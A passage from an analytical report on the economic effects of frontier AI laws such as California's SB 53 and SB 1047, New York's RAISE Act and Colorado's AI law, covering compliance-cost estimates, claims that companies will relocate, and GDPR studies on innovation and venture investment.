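| Summaries of internal risks | 400 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Incident reporting | 300 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Whistleblower channel | 250 hours | 700 hours |
| Redaction and record-keeping | 250 hours | 1,500 hours |
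| Total | 3,000 hours | 12,000 hours |
| Work it would do anyway | 750 hours | 8,000 hours |
| Hours due to SB 53 | 2,250 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Cost at $250 an hour | $562,500 | $1 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.11% | 0.005% |

The smaller developer pays less in dollars, but its cost as a share of revenue is more than twenty times as large. If it also chose to buy a $450,000 audit, that share would rise to 0.2%.

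The hours are guesses, so it helps to work backward from a cost of 1% of revenue. For SB 53 to cost the smaller developer that much, compliance would have to take 20,000 hours a year, or eleven people working full time. For the larger developer, it would have to take about 440 people. Someone who claims that the law's paperwork is a serious burden on these companies should be able to say what work would require that many people.

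The smaller developer's costs rise sharply when its sales cross the $500 million threshold. Suppose crossing it costs the full $562,500 and the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. About $2.8 million in extra sales would then cover the cost, so only a company within about 1% of the threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

The row for work the developer would do anyway is the easiest to manipulate. It should describe what the company would do without the law, which may differ from what it did before the law. If competition would have led the larger developer to stop publishing its framework in 2027 without SB 53, the cost of publishing it from then on is a cost of SB 53.

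The deduction also depends on the rule. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice went far beyond industry practice. Developers who sign it must, for example, decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept, and must model how specific disasters might unfold. Deducting two-thirds of the work, as in the larger developer's column, would probably underestimate the cost of complying with the Code.

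### What the hours leave out

Delay could cost more than all the paperwork. The larger developer earns about $385 million a week. If a new model would raise its revenue by 10%, each week of delay costs it up to $38 million, nearly forty times the yearly cost in the table. The loss would be smaller if customers bought later. There may be no delay, because SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day of the release, and staff can write it while testing continues. Finding out whether these laws have made developers release models later requires evidence from after the laws took effect.

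The estimate also omits legal risk. A 5% yearly chance of a $1 million penalty under SB 53 has an expected cost of $50,000 a year. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for the larger developer would be 3% of turnover, or $600 million, so a 1% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $6 million. Lawyers' fees and damage to the company's reputation would add to these costs. A developer can avoid most of this risk by obeying the law, but not all of it if the rules are unclear.

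An hourly wage can also understate the value of someone's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the Commerce reports would need input from the teams that run the computers, develop the models, test them for dangers and forecast customer demand. If a developer can't hire another specialist in dangerous capabilities, it loses an hour of research for every hour its current specialists spend on a form.

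The cost of disclosure is hard to estimate. SB 53 allows redactions and exempts summaries of internal risks from California's public records law, but a leak could still give a competitor information worth far more than the hours spent writing it down. CCIA and SIIA both reasonably objected to the Commerce Department's plan to collect sensitive reports by email, a problem that was cheap to fix.

Adding together the estimates for overlapping laws can overstate the total. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster expects the amended law to make multistate compliance easier for large developers. If an analyst estimates 2,250 hours for each law and adds them, the 4,500-hour total counts much of the work twice. But New York's law adds some work of its own. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it gives a new state office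 the power to write further rules, and the cost of complying with those can't be estimated until they are written.

Supporters of regulation also leave out a figure. The Future Society suggests that compliance improves a company's reputation and its access to business customers. That may be true, but the group doesn't estimate what these benefits are worth, so there is no amount to subtract from the cost of compliance.

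### How accurate past forecasts were

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost forecasts with what companies later paid for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated the total cost of three.

By contrast, forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost per factory or per ton of pollution removed, were often accurate for rules from the two main US agencies in the sample, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which left companies free to find cheaper methods.

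Total costs came out lower than forecast largely because the rules changed companies' behavior less than regulators had expected. Some companies didn't fully comply, and in other cases regulators had misjudged what companies were already doing. The lower costs are therefore poor support for the argument that regulation is a bargain, because a rule that changes less also achieves less. The White House's Office of Management and Budget found a similar pattern when it reviewed 47 rules in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005). Agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, especially benefits.

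Paperwork estimates, the closest match to frontier rules, are also sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

These findings don't give a correction factor for AI laws. Most of the older rules made companies install equipment or change materials, which could get cheaper as engineers found better methods. Frontier rules mostly require skilled people to test, write and decide. AI may make some of that work cheaper, but regulators may also ask for more of it as models become more capable.

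The difference between total and unit costs does apply here. Suppose Claude's figure of 1,140 hours per company was right for the Commerce rule, and only two companies had to report, which is how many developers CSIS found above the same computing threshold in 2026. The total would be 2,280 hours. The Commerce Department would have underestimated the hours per company by a factor of more than three but overestimated the total by a factor of two. The real number of companies would probably have been higher, because owners of large computing clusters also had to report. Still, the trade associations and the department could both have been partly right.

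## Testing predictions that companies will leave

People who predict that an AI law will drive companies out of a state seldom explain what a company would gain by leaving. Someone who owes a tax because they live in California can avoid it by moving out of the state. But whether a frontier AI rule applies depends mostly on what a developer has trained, so a developer that moves usually still has to comply.

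### Whether moving would help

The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't support the claim that a developer can escape the law by moving out of California. The bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition doesn't mention location, so a company that has trained such a model keeps the same duties if it moves its head office from San Francisco to Austin. Putting the model in a small Nevada subsidiary wouldn't avoid the heavier duties either, because the $500 million revenue test includes affiliated companies.

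Wiener made the same point about SB 1047. According to Fortune (2024), he called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument" because, he said, the bill would still cover those that kept serving Californians. The bill's text did not settle whether it would cover them, so a court would have had to decide.

A state law doesn't bind every developer in the world just because its definitions don't mention location. The US Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade with other states, under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. A developer with no staff, customers or users in California could argue strongly that SB 53 doesn't bind it, but one that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would have a much weaker case.

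New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that California's law has no such clause, and that New York's could help protect the RAISE Act from a constitutional challenge.

Moving staff might change how one part of SB 53 applies. Its whistleblower rules are in California's Labor Code, which mostly protects people who work in the state, so a developer that moved its safety team to Seattle might have fewer protected employees. A company seems unlikely to relocate for that reason alone.

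Companies can still leave because of a law that would apply to them even after they moved. Executives might take the law as a sign that stricter ones are coming, or they might want to protest it. But a forecaster who relies on such motives should say so, because they are harder to check than a saving in compliance costs.

### What counts as leaving

In a letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead California's "engineers and entrepreneurs to leave". The company also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". These are three different outcomes, and each would harm the state in a different way.

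| What the company does | Does it avoid SB 53? | What California loses |
|---|---|---|
| Registers as a company in another state | No | Almost nothing |
| Moves its head office | No | Some senior jobs and the income tax on them |
| Moves research staff | No, except perhaps some whistleblower duties | Jobs, income tax and expertise |
| Opens its next office elsewhere | No | Growth it might otherwise have had |
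| Withholds a model from Californians | Not under the text, though a court might limit the law's reach | Use of the model |

Many Californian technology companies are already registered in Delaware, so registering in another state does not mean that a company is leaving. California also loses less corporate tax than one might expect when a head office moves, because it taxes most multistate companies according to their sales in the state, wherever their executives work.

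Journalists tend to report on head office moves. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees in San Francisco moves its official address and 40 executives to Austin. The move would make headlines, but California would keep 98% of the jobs. Few people would notice if another company kept its head office in San Francisco and put its next 1,000 employees in New York, but California would miss out on many more jobs.

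For every reported departure, a reader should find out what moved, how many jobs went with it, when the company decided to move, and whether the law still applies to the company.

### The Encina analysis of SB 1047

The most developed forecast of departures from California is *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a six-page analysis by the economics firm Encina Advisors, dated 12 August 2024. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of SB 1047.

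Encina did not estimate how many companies or jobs would leave, or by when, explaining that the industry was too new for the loss to be easily quantified. That is a fair reason not to give a number, but the same uncertainty is a reason not to state that companies "will" leave.

Encina Advisors has given numbers for other bills. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses* (2022) lists the firm's estimates for four of them, from about 2,100 jobs for a bill on publishing pay data to between 340,600 and 1.02 million for a 32-hour working week. The firm's *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025) estimates that a bill on automated decisions about employees would cost businesses at least $523.7 million a year. A reader can dispute those figures by changing their assumptions, but can't do the same with "substantial portions", which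 could mean 5% of the industry or 50%.

Encina argued that start-ups couldn't tell whether the bill covered them. The firm wrote that it was unclear whether the $100 million training cost included salaries, data or earlier training runs, and that cheaper computing would bring more models over the threshold. Its only source for both points was a question-and-answer page from a16z, an investor that opposed the bill. An economist should first check the bill's text to see what it covers. The final text, amended after Encina wrote, measured the cost at the average market price of cloud computing, which leaves out salaries and data purchases.

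Encina cited research in which a single method of attack got several chatbots to produce objectionable content despite their safeguards. It reasoned that large developers might therefore be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk. This was a serious concern about liability, but a developer in Texas would have had the same problem. Encina suggested that moving to another state "could be attractive" without considering whether the bill would still apply there.

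Several of the analysis's supporting numbers are also wrong or easy to misread:

- Encina wrote that California's capital gains tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase". The increase is 132%, so the mistake understates the growth.
- It gave $1.86 billion as the income tax paid by workers in "one AI-related industry". That industry is research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, apart from nanotechnology and biotechnology. It includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also laboratories that work on batteries or aircraft.
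- It reported that the Bay Area had 59% of US AI job postings in late 2023, and that all of California had 15.31% in 2023. Both can't be true of the same set of postings, so the two data companies must have counted different things.

The tax figure can still give a sense of scale. Dividing $1.86 billion by the industry's 111,259 workers gives about $16,700 per worker. If SB 1047 had caused 1,000 such workers to leave, California would have lost about $17 million a year in income tax, or about $167 million if 10,000 had left. Encina could have shown legislators a range like this without claiming to know which figure was right.

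### Who paid for the analysis

The analysis does not name a client, but the California Foundation for Commerce and Education lists it among its reports. The foundation is a nonprofit affiliated with CalChamber, which led the business coalition against SB 1047. CalChamber promoted the findings in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, repeating the 32% error, but did not say who commissioned the work.

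CalChamber has been more open on other occasions. Its *Report Concludes AB 566 Threatens California’s Economy, Consumers, Small Businesses* (2025) describes a study of a privacy bill by a different consultancy, and states in the first sentence that CalChamber commissioned it.

It is reasonable to treat the Encina analysis as sponsored, because an affiliate of the bill's leading opponent published it. But there isn't enough evidence to say that CalChamber paid for it.

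### Reusing Encina's baselines

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Encina's forecast is untested. But the firm collected several measures of California's position in 2023 and early 2024, and a researcher can update them to look for an effect of SB 53.

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office published newer values for two of these measures, using 2024 data. *Forbes AI 50 2026* (Ferretti, 2026) gives the latest value for a third, the number of Californian companies on Forbes' yearly list of 50 promising private AI companies.

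| Measure | Encina's figure | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies on the Forbes AI 50 with head offices in California | 32 (April 2024) | 33 (April 2026) |
| Bay Area share of global funding for AI start-ups | 52.6% (2023) | More than half (2024) |
| California's share of US AI job postings | 15.31% (2023) | 15.7% (2024) |

Only the Forbes count covers any time after SB 53 took effect, and Forbes published that list just three and a half months later. The count shows no sign of an exodus, but it is a weak test. Twenty of the 50 companies were new to the list in 2026, so new Californian companies could have replaced others that had left. It would be better to check where each of the 32 companies from 2024 is now. Some will have moved, and others will have closed or been bought, which doesn't count as leaving.

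Most companies on the list also have few or no duties under SB 53, so if they left, it would have to be for a reason other than the cost of complying with it.

The funding share has a different weakness because a few companies can dominate it. In 2023 the Bay Area received 52.6% of the money but only 16.6% of the deals, because a few companies raised enormous sums. Funding has since become more concentrated. According to Ferretti, the 2026 Forbes companies had raised $305.6 billion in total, of which OpenAI had raised $182.6 billion, or 60%. California's share of that money could therefore stay high even if dozens of small companies left, or collapse if OpenAI moved.

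Two other figures will be useful later. Gil (2026) found in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* that the Bay Area held 91% of the world's private AI company value on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. Site Selection counted 70 San Francisco companies among the 500 most highly capitalized AI firms, using 2026 PitchBook data. Neither figure is comparable to Encina's 52.6%, which measures one year's investment. The value of existing companies could rise even if new investment went elsewhere.

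### The developers SB 53 covers

A researcher can look up where each covered developer is based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had head offices in the Bay Area when Newsom signed the law. Microsoft's is near Seattle, but that doesn't exempt it from the law. In 2026, Site Selection still listed OpenAI as the leading San Francisco company in the PitchBook data.

New offices elsewhere are harder to interpret, because a developer that triples its staff will probably open offices in many cities whatever California does. Companies also build data centers where land and electricity are available. xAI was training models in Memphis, Tennessee, before SB 53 existed.

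The share of each developer's staff who work in California would be more informative. Developers don't routinely publish it, but their job advertisements usually give a location. Suppose a developer advertised 400 jobs in mid-2025, 300 of them in California, and 700 a year later, 420 of them in California. It advertised more jobs in the state, but California's share fell from 75% to 60%. If the share also fell by 15 points at AI companies that SB 53 doesn't cover, the law is probably not the cause. If the share didn't fall at those companies, the law is a more plausible cause. However, SB 53 covers only a handful of developers, so one company's decision to open a research center in London could account for the whole difference.

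Even if every covered developer stays, that wouldn't show that they would have stayed under SB 1047, which demanded more.

### Other reasons to leave California

Departures from California in late 2025 are especially hard to attribute to AI regulation because of a proposed wealth tax. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, including their ownership of companies. *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (Kaplow, 2026) reports that opponents argued the tax would drive the wealthy out of the state. Voters rejected it in November 2026.

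According to IBTimes UK's *The Exodus Continues* (2026), the tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026. SB 53 took effect on the same day, so comparing departures before and after that date can't separate SB 53's effect from the tax's.

Looking at what each departure would have achieved helps identify the reason for it. A founder who moved to Florida in December 2025 could have avoided the tax, but their company would still have had to comply with SB 53, so the tax is the likelier reason. A founder who moved in March 2026 was too late to avoid the tax, though fear of future taxes could still have played a part. In either case, the founder may have moved without the company.

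Counting the technology companies that leave while legislators debate a bill doesn't show how many left because of it. The best-known departures of 2024 are an example. In July, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their head offices from California to Texas. He said the reason was a new state law about what schools must tell parents about a child's gender identity. The following month, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047.

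### OpenAI's remark about Europe

On 24 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

At the time, OpenAI had no European office to close, so leaving could only have meant withdrawing ChatGPT and its other products. Nothing less would have avoided the Act, which applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. OpenAI announced its first foreign office, in London, that June, and one in Dublin in September. It later added offices in Paris, Brussels and Munich. All of these except London count as evidence about the EU, which Britain had already left.

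The prediction that OpenAI would leave has not come true. Altman's actual statement is harder to judge because he said only what OpenAI would do if it couldn't comply, and OpenAI evidently decided that it could.

He was also talking about a draft, which negotiators changed before it became law. If lawmakers soften a rule because a company threatens to leave, nobody learns whether the company would have left. We can test only the threats that lawmakers ignored, perhaps because they didn't believe them. So a long record of empty threats would not prove that the next one is empty.

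New offices don't show that the Act was harmless, either. OpenAI was growing quickly everywhere and might have hired more people in Europe without the law. A company can also keep its offices open while delaying a product.

### Surveys about moving

Surveys can collect many companies' plans at once, but a company can say it might leave without having to follow through. In late 2022, appliedAI and several European AI associations surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU about the proposed AI Act. They reported that 16% were considering stopping AI development or moving outside the EU.

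Sixteen percent of 113 companies is about 18. The published figure also combines companies considering dropping AI features with those considering leaving Europe. A start-up that drops an AI feature but stays in Munich hasn't left Europe, and one that moves to Boston may still be developing the same product for European customers, in which case the Act still applies to it. "Considering" either plan could mean anything from a remark at a board meeting to a signed lease.

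The sample was not random, and start-ups worried about the Act may have been more likely to respond. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

appliedAI apparently never reported how many of the 113 start-ups moved. The appliedAI Institute's 2026 study of German start-ups can't fill the gap, because a company that had left Germany would be missing from it.

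Researchers could design a survey so that its predictions can be checked later. They would ask about relocation separately from other plans, ask whether the company had already taken steps such as looking for an office, and record company names so that they could look them up two years later. Suppose 16 of 100 start-ups say they may move, and two of those 16 do. If eight of the other 84 also move, the rates are 12.5% and 9.5%. With so few companies, that difference is too small to show that the start-ups that talked about leaving were more likely to go.

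### New York

In 2025, critics of New York's RAISE Act predicted that developers would withhold their best models from New Yorkers. The act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replied that developers would have no economic reason to do so.

Under the law's wording, withholding a model from New York is a more logical response than moving out of the state. A developer that closes its Manhattan office is still covered if New Yorkers can use its model. To avoid the law, it would have to develop, deploy and operate the model entirely outside New York. It would then give up customers in one of the country's largest state economies to avoid duties it mostly has in California already.

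The prediction is untested because the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. MultiState explains that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law doesn't. The part of the prediction about that ban will therefore stay untested.

Researchers still have a few weeks before the law takes effect to record which models each developer offers in New York and how many of its advertised jobs are there. New York had 5.29% of US AI job postings in 2023, according to the data Encina used, but that figure includes employers of every kind, so it would barely change if a frontier developer left.

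### Colorado's 98 companies

Colorado has the most detailed public count of departures. The Colorado Chamber Foundation, part of a business group, tracks companies that have moved out of the state or considered locating there but chose somewhere else. Its 2026 report counted 98 such companies since 2019. Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* says 27 of those decisions came in 2025.

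That leaves 71 for the previous six years, or about 12 a year, so the 2025 count was more than twice the earlier average. The legislature passed the state's AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, so the timing is consistent with the law having an effect. But the foundation finds its cases in company announcements, layoff notices and federal filings, so the count also depends on how thoroughly its researchers search. Colorado's economy was also weak, and The Colorado Sun reports that the state lost 11,700 jobs in 2025, its first yearly loss since 2010 apart from the pandemic.

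An opinion piece in The Colorado Sun cites the Colorado Chamber Foundation report as a sign that the AI law helped start a "tech-exodus". The chamber's explanation is broader, and Axios reports that it mainly blames environmental and labor rules. According to The Gazette's *Exit of corporate HQs cited in Colorado Chamber Foundation report*, the reasons in the tracker include taxes, particular regulations and the availability of skilled workers. The report also acknowledges that companies often don't give a reason.

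The destinations don't clearly show that regulation caused the moves. Texas gained 21 of the 98, but California came second. A company that moves from Colorado to California is probably not looking for a state with fewer rules, although it may want to avoid Colorado's AI law.

The Colorado Sun examined several of the 98 and found that some had little to do with Colorado's laws:

- Leprino Foods, a Denver cheesemaker, closed a plant in California and shifted the work to Texas. The plant was old, and The Fresno Bee reported high operating costs in California.
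- Meyer Burger, a European solar company, canceled a factory in Colorado Springs that would have employed 350 people after a major customer went bankrupt. It later closed its whole US business.
- Techstars, which invests in start-ups, moved its head office from Boulder to New York in 2024 to be closer to funding and talent. It is now restarting its Boulder program.

These cases show that a reader can't treat the total as a measure of harm from regulation, let alone from one AI law, though they don't discredit the other 95.

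The governor's office answered the tracker with a count of its own. The three counts in the dispute measure different things.

| Count | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber Foundation tracker, since 2019 | 98 companies, 13,607 jobs | Departures, and projects that went to other states |
| Head offices of public companies, since 2022 | 70 lost, 36 gained | Companies that file with the federal securities regulator |
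| State tax credit program, since 2019 | 160 companies, 42,767 projected jobs | Companies that chose Colorado and qualified for the credit |

The tracker leaves out companies that arrived, while the state's list leaves out those that left. The state's job figures are also projections, and some of those companies might have come without the tax credit. Only the head office count includes both gains and losses, and it shows a net loss of 34. But that count can also change when one company buys another, so readers would need to know how many of the 70 moved.

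The 13,607 jobs, spread over seven years, are about 0.45% of Colorado's payroll employment, but the foundation could measure the effect on jobs in only some of its cases. In the Common Sense Institute's model, the AI law alone would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030.

### The business leaders and the governor

In April 2026, 230 business and technology leaders wrote in an open letter to Colorado's legislators that founders and investors had come to see the state as "less predictable and less competitive" and were looking elsewhere to expand. Their case doesn't depend on the tracker. Dan Caruso, a telecoms entrepreneur who often speaks for the group, told The Colorado Sun that the problem was the cumulative effect of many laws and signals, including restrictions on housing and land use. Caruso himself has no plans to leave Colorado.

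An effect like that could be large even if no company names the AI law as its reason for leaving. But it is very hard to test, because any departure fits the explanation. The group could make its claim testable by predicting what should happen now that the legislature has replaced the law. If the AI law caused much of the damage, Colorado's share of venture investment should recover compared with similar states. If it doesn't, either the law mattered less than the group thought or the state's reputation takes longer to repair.

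Governor Jared Polis signed the letter, but PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) reports that he also told the Wall Street Journal that "far more" companies were moving to Colorado than leaving. The state's list of 160 companies against the chamber's 98 gives his claim some support, but the two lists aren't comparable, and the head office figures suggest the opposite. State Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the AI law, called the threats to relocate a "scare tactic". That may be true of some of them, but she would need evidence of what the companies did next to show it.

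Palantir, a data analysis company, is the strongest case for a link to the AI law. It moved its head office from Denver to Miami in early 2026, and its securities filings had mentioned the law as a possible burden, according to PYMNTS. But public companies list many risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Palantir's mention of the law there is not a stated reason for moving. The move also wouldn't have freed Palantir from the law, because SB 24-205 applied to developers doing business in Colorado. xAI, which has no head office in Colorado, sued to block the law, so it evidently expected to be covered.

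Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company near Denver, may provide another test. Its chief executive, Blake Scholl, complained about regulatory delays and said, "We might leave," but gave no date. If Boom moves, a researcher should check whether the AI law had anything to do with it, since Scholl's complaint was about project delays.

The Colorado Chamber's own poll has a similar limitation. Axios reports that 26% of businesses were considering investment opportunities outside the state in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. The rise may reflect growing dissatisfaction with Colorado or more interest in expanding, since a company can open a warehouse in Arizona without closing anything in Denver.

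### Companies that never started

Trackers miss companies that were never founded and companies whose founders chose another state from the start. Opponents of regulation are right that these losses could be larger than the visible ones, because founders can start a company almost anywhere, while moving an established one means persuading hundreds of employees to move too.

SB 53 exempts nearly all new companies from most of its duties, so founders are most likely to be deterred by regulation they expect later. They have some reason to worry, since the legislature wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

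Researchers can check whether a state's share of new companies fell after a law passed, even though they can't list the companies that would have started there without it. Suppose California had 60% of new American AI start-ups before SB 53 and 57% afterward. If founders started 1,000 nationwide in the year after the law, California would have 30 fewer than at its old share, even if no company had left. The drop measures the law's effect only if nothing else changed California's share. Higher rents in San Francisco or generous grants in Texas could also lower it.

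People who leave OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to start companies would make a more focused sample. They understand frontier AI rules better than most founders, and many already live in the Bay Area, so a decision to start elsewhere is more informative. A researcher could record where they founded their companies in the three years before SB 53 and the three years after, and ask those who left California why they did so, without mentioning regulation first.

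## What studies of other regulation can show

The best measurements of how regulation affects innovation come from laws that aren't about frontier AI. Economists have studied how Europe's data protection law affected start-up funding, apps and profits, how French labor rules affect patenting, and what happened when Italy briefly lost access to ChatGPT. Several of these studies found real harm. Readers can judge how much of this evidence applies to a law like SB 53 by checking how similar that law is to the ones studied.

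### Venture deals after the GDPR

The EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. People in the EU can ask a company to show them their personal data or delete it. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, examines whether the law affected investment in young technology companies. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a law affects with the change in a similar group that it doesn't. The venture capital figures in the Colorado model come from this line of research.

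Suppose European start-ups closed 100 deals a month before the law and 90 afterward, while American start-ups went from 100 to 120. European deals fell by 10%. But if they would have grown as fast as American deals without the law, there would have been 120 a month, so the law reduced them by 25%. This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts the American change (+20) from the European change (−10), which gives −30 deals a month.

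Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains that this method assumes the two groups were following similar trends before the law and that the law did not affect the comparison group. The second assumption is doubtful when money can cross borders. If investors had moved ten of the 20 extra American deals out of Europe because of the law, American deals would have reached only 110 without it. Europe's shortfall would then be 20 out of 110, or 18%, and the simple calculation would have exaggerated the harm.

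*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021), a summary by Jia, Jin and Wagman of their own research, reports that European start-ups had 26.1% fewer monthly deals relative to American ones after enforcement of the GDPR began. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%. The GDPR is a believable cause because European and American deals had followed similar trends before 2016, and a comparison with countries outside the United States also showed a large fall. The effect was also strongest for new companies, companies that depend on data and companies that sell to consumers, which a privacy law should hurt most.

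The 26.1% is a shortfall against an estimate of what would have happened without the regulation, so the number of European deals didn't necessarily drop by a quarter. It also measures funding, which is only indirect evidence of innovation, since some of the companies that missed out might have failed anyway.

### Whether the fall in deals lasted

The effect was larger in the first six months than later, though Jia, Jin and Wagman found that part of it continued into 2019. In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), they and other co-authors found that deals led by US investors fell by 20.6% relative to American ventures, and the money in them by 13.2%. The estimated falls for European investors, 13.0% and 4.5%, were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain them. NBER, the research network that published the paper,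 adds in its summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), that the American pullback eased over time.

So the fall shrank, but this work can't show whether it disappeared, because even the 2025 paper uses data that end in 2019. Adding later data would be of limited help, since the pandemic disrupted investment everywhere from early 2020.

In a later revision of the same paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) changed the method. They compared the gap between data-heavy and other industries in Europe with the same gap in the United States. This cancels out any slump that hit all European start-ups equally, which makes the result more convincing, but it also cancels out any harm the GDPR did to all start-ups equally. They found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones. This finding is narrower than the original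 26.1%, so a citation of "the GDPR study" needs to specify the version.

Jia and Wagman received support from the organization Data Catalyst, but their work has held up reasonably well through several changes of method and remains the best evidence that a technology law can reduce investment.

### A third of the apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported a much bigger effect. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that more than a third left when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

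The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the loss was not confined to unpopular apps. Janßen and colleagues think this is because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages weak-looking projects also stops some that would have succeeded. They included this in a model of the app market and estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by 32% in the long run.

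The study's comparison group is weak. The GDPR covers any app that handles EU residents' data, wherever its developer lives, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding apps the law didn't affect and relied mostly on the change over time.

Within days, the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected in *Response* that Google was removing many apps from its store at the time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The decline began about two months before the GDPR took effect, in late March 2018, when 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple's store, whose developers had to obey the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, and it had been shrinking at a similar rate beforehand.

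Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and concluded that the changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. I find Kollnig and Binns more persuasive about the apps that left, since a hundred thousand developers don't usually quit on the same day. Their comparison with Apple is imperfect, because Apple had always removed outdated apps and so had fewer marginal ones to lose. Their case is also weaker for the fall in new apps, which they attribute to Google's stricter review and changed search results without measuring either.

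A 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already built. The developers were reporting what they had done, which is better evidence than stated intentions, but we can't work out from their answers how many of the missing apps the law removed.

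### Profits and stored data

In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared companies around the world by their exposure to EU markets, so they didn't need an unaffected country for comparison. They reasoned that the GDPR should cost a company more if its industry sells heavily to Europeans. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales didn't, so the harm seems to have come from higher costs.

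People also quote an 8% fall in profit from this research, which the bank Citi funded. The Living Library's *The GDPR effect*, which reprints an earlier account by Frey and Presidente, gives that figure for all companies that target EU markets. The two figures describe different groups of companies in different versions of the study, so they don't form a range. Neither measures innovation. A company whose profit falls from €10 million to €9.79 million might cut its research budget, or it might pay its shareholders less instead.

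Using records from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that EU companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones after the GDPR and did 15% less processing. According to Johnson, these effects grew over time and reached that size in the law's second year. The later data on venture deals showed no such growth.

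One of the GDPR's aims was to reduce the amount of personal data that companies keep, so a 26% fall is not necessarily a sign of harm. Demirer and colleagues also estimated that the GDPR acted like a 22% rise in the price of data but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Total costs rose so little because data is a small part of what most companies pay for. If an input makes up 2% of a company's costs and its price rises by 22%, total costs rise by about 0.44%, or €44,000 for a company with €10 million in costs.

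The 26% measures the effect of privacy regulation on one input, so it is a mistake to quote it as the cost to the whole company. The same check works on any AI rule, and it requires knowing which input the rule makes more expensive and how much of the company's budget goes on that input.

Johnson's review finds that most GDPR studies document some harm to companies, but he calls the evidence on innovation itself "more mixed". He also cautions that enforcement was patchy. In May 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology companies they shared visitors' data with, but they returned to their old numbers within months. A study of the GDPR therefore measures the effects of the law as companies obeyed it and regulators enforced it, which may be quite different from the effects of the law as written.

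### French companies with 49 employees

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labor rules in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). A company that reaches 50 employees takes on new duties, such as creating a works council and sharing profits with its staff. The economists used patents to measure innovation and found that the share of companies with new patents drops sharply just below the threshold.

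They also looked at what companies do when foreign demand for their products rises. Most innovate more, but those with just under 50 employees respond much less. If a company with 48 employees invents something successful, it will have to hire people to make and sell it, and with the second hire it reaches 50 employees and takes on all the duties at once. The invention is therefore worth less to that company than to one with 20 employees or 200.

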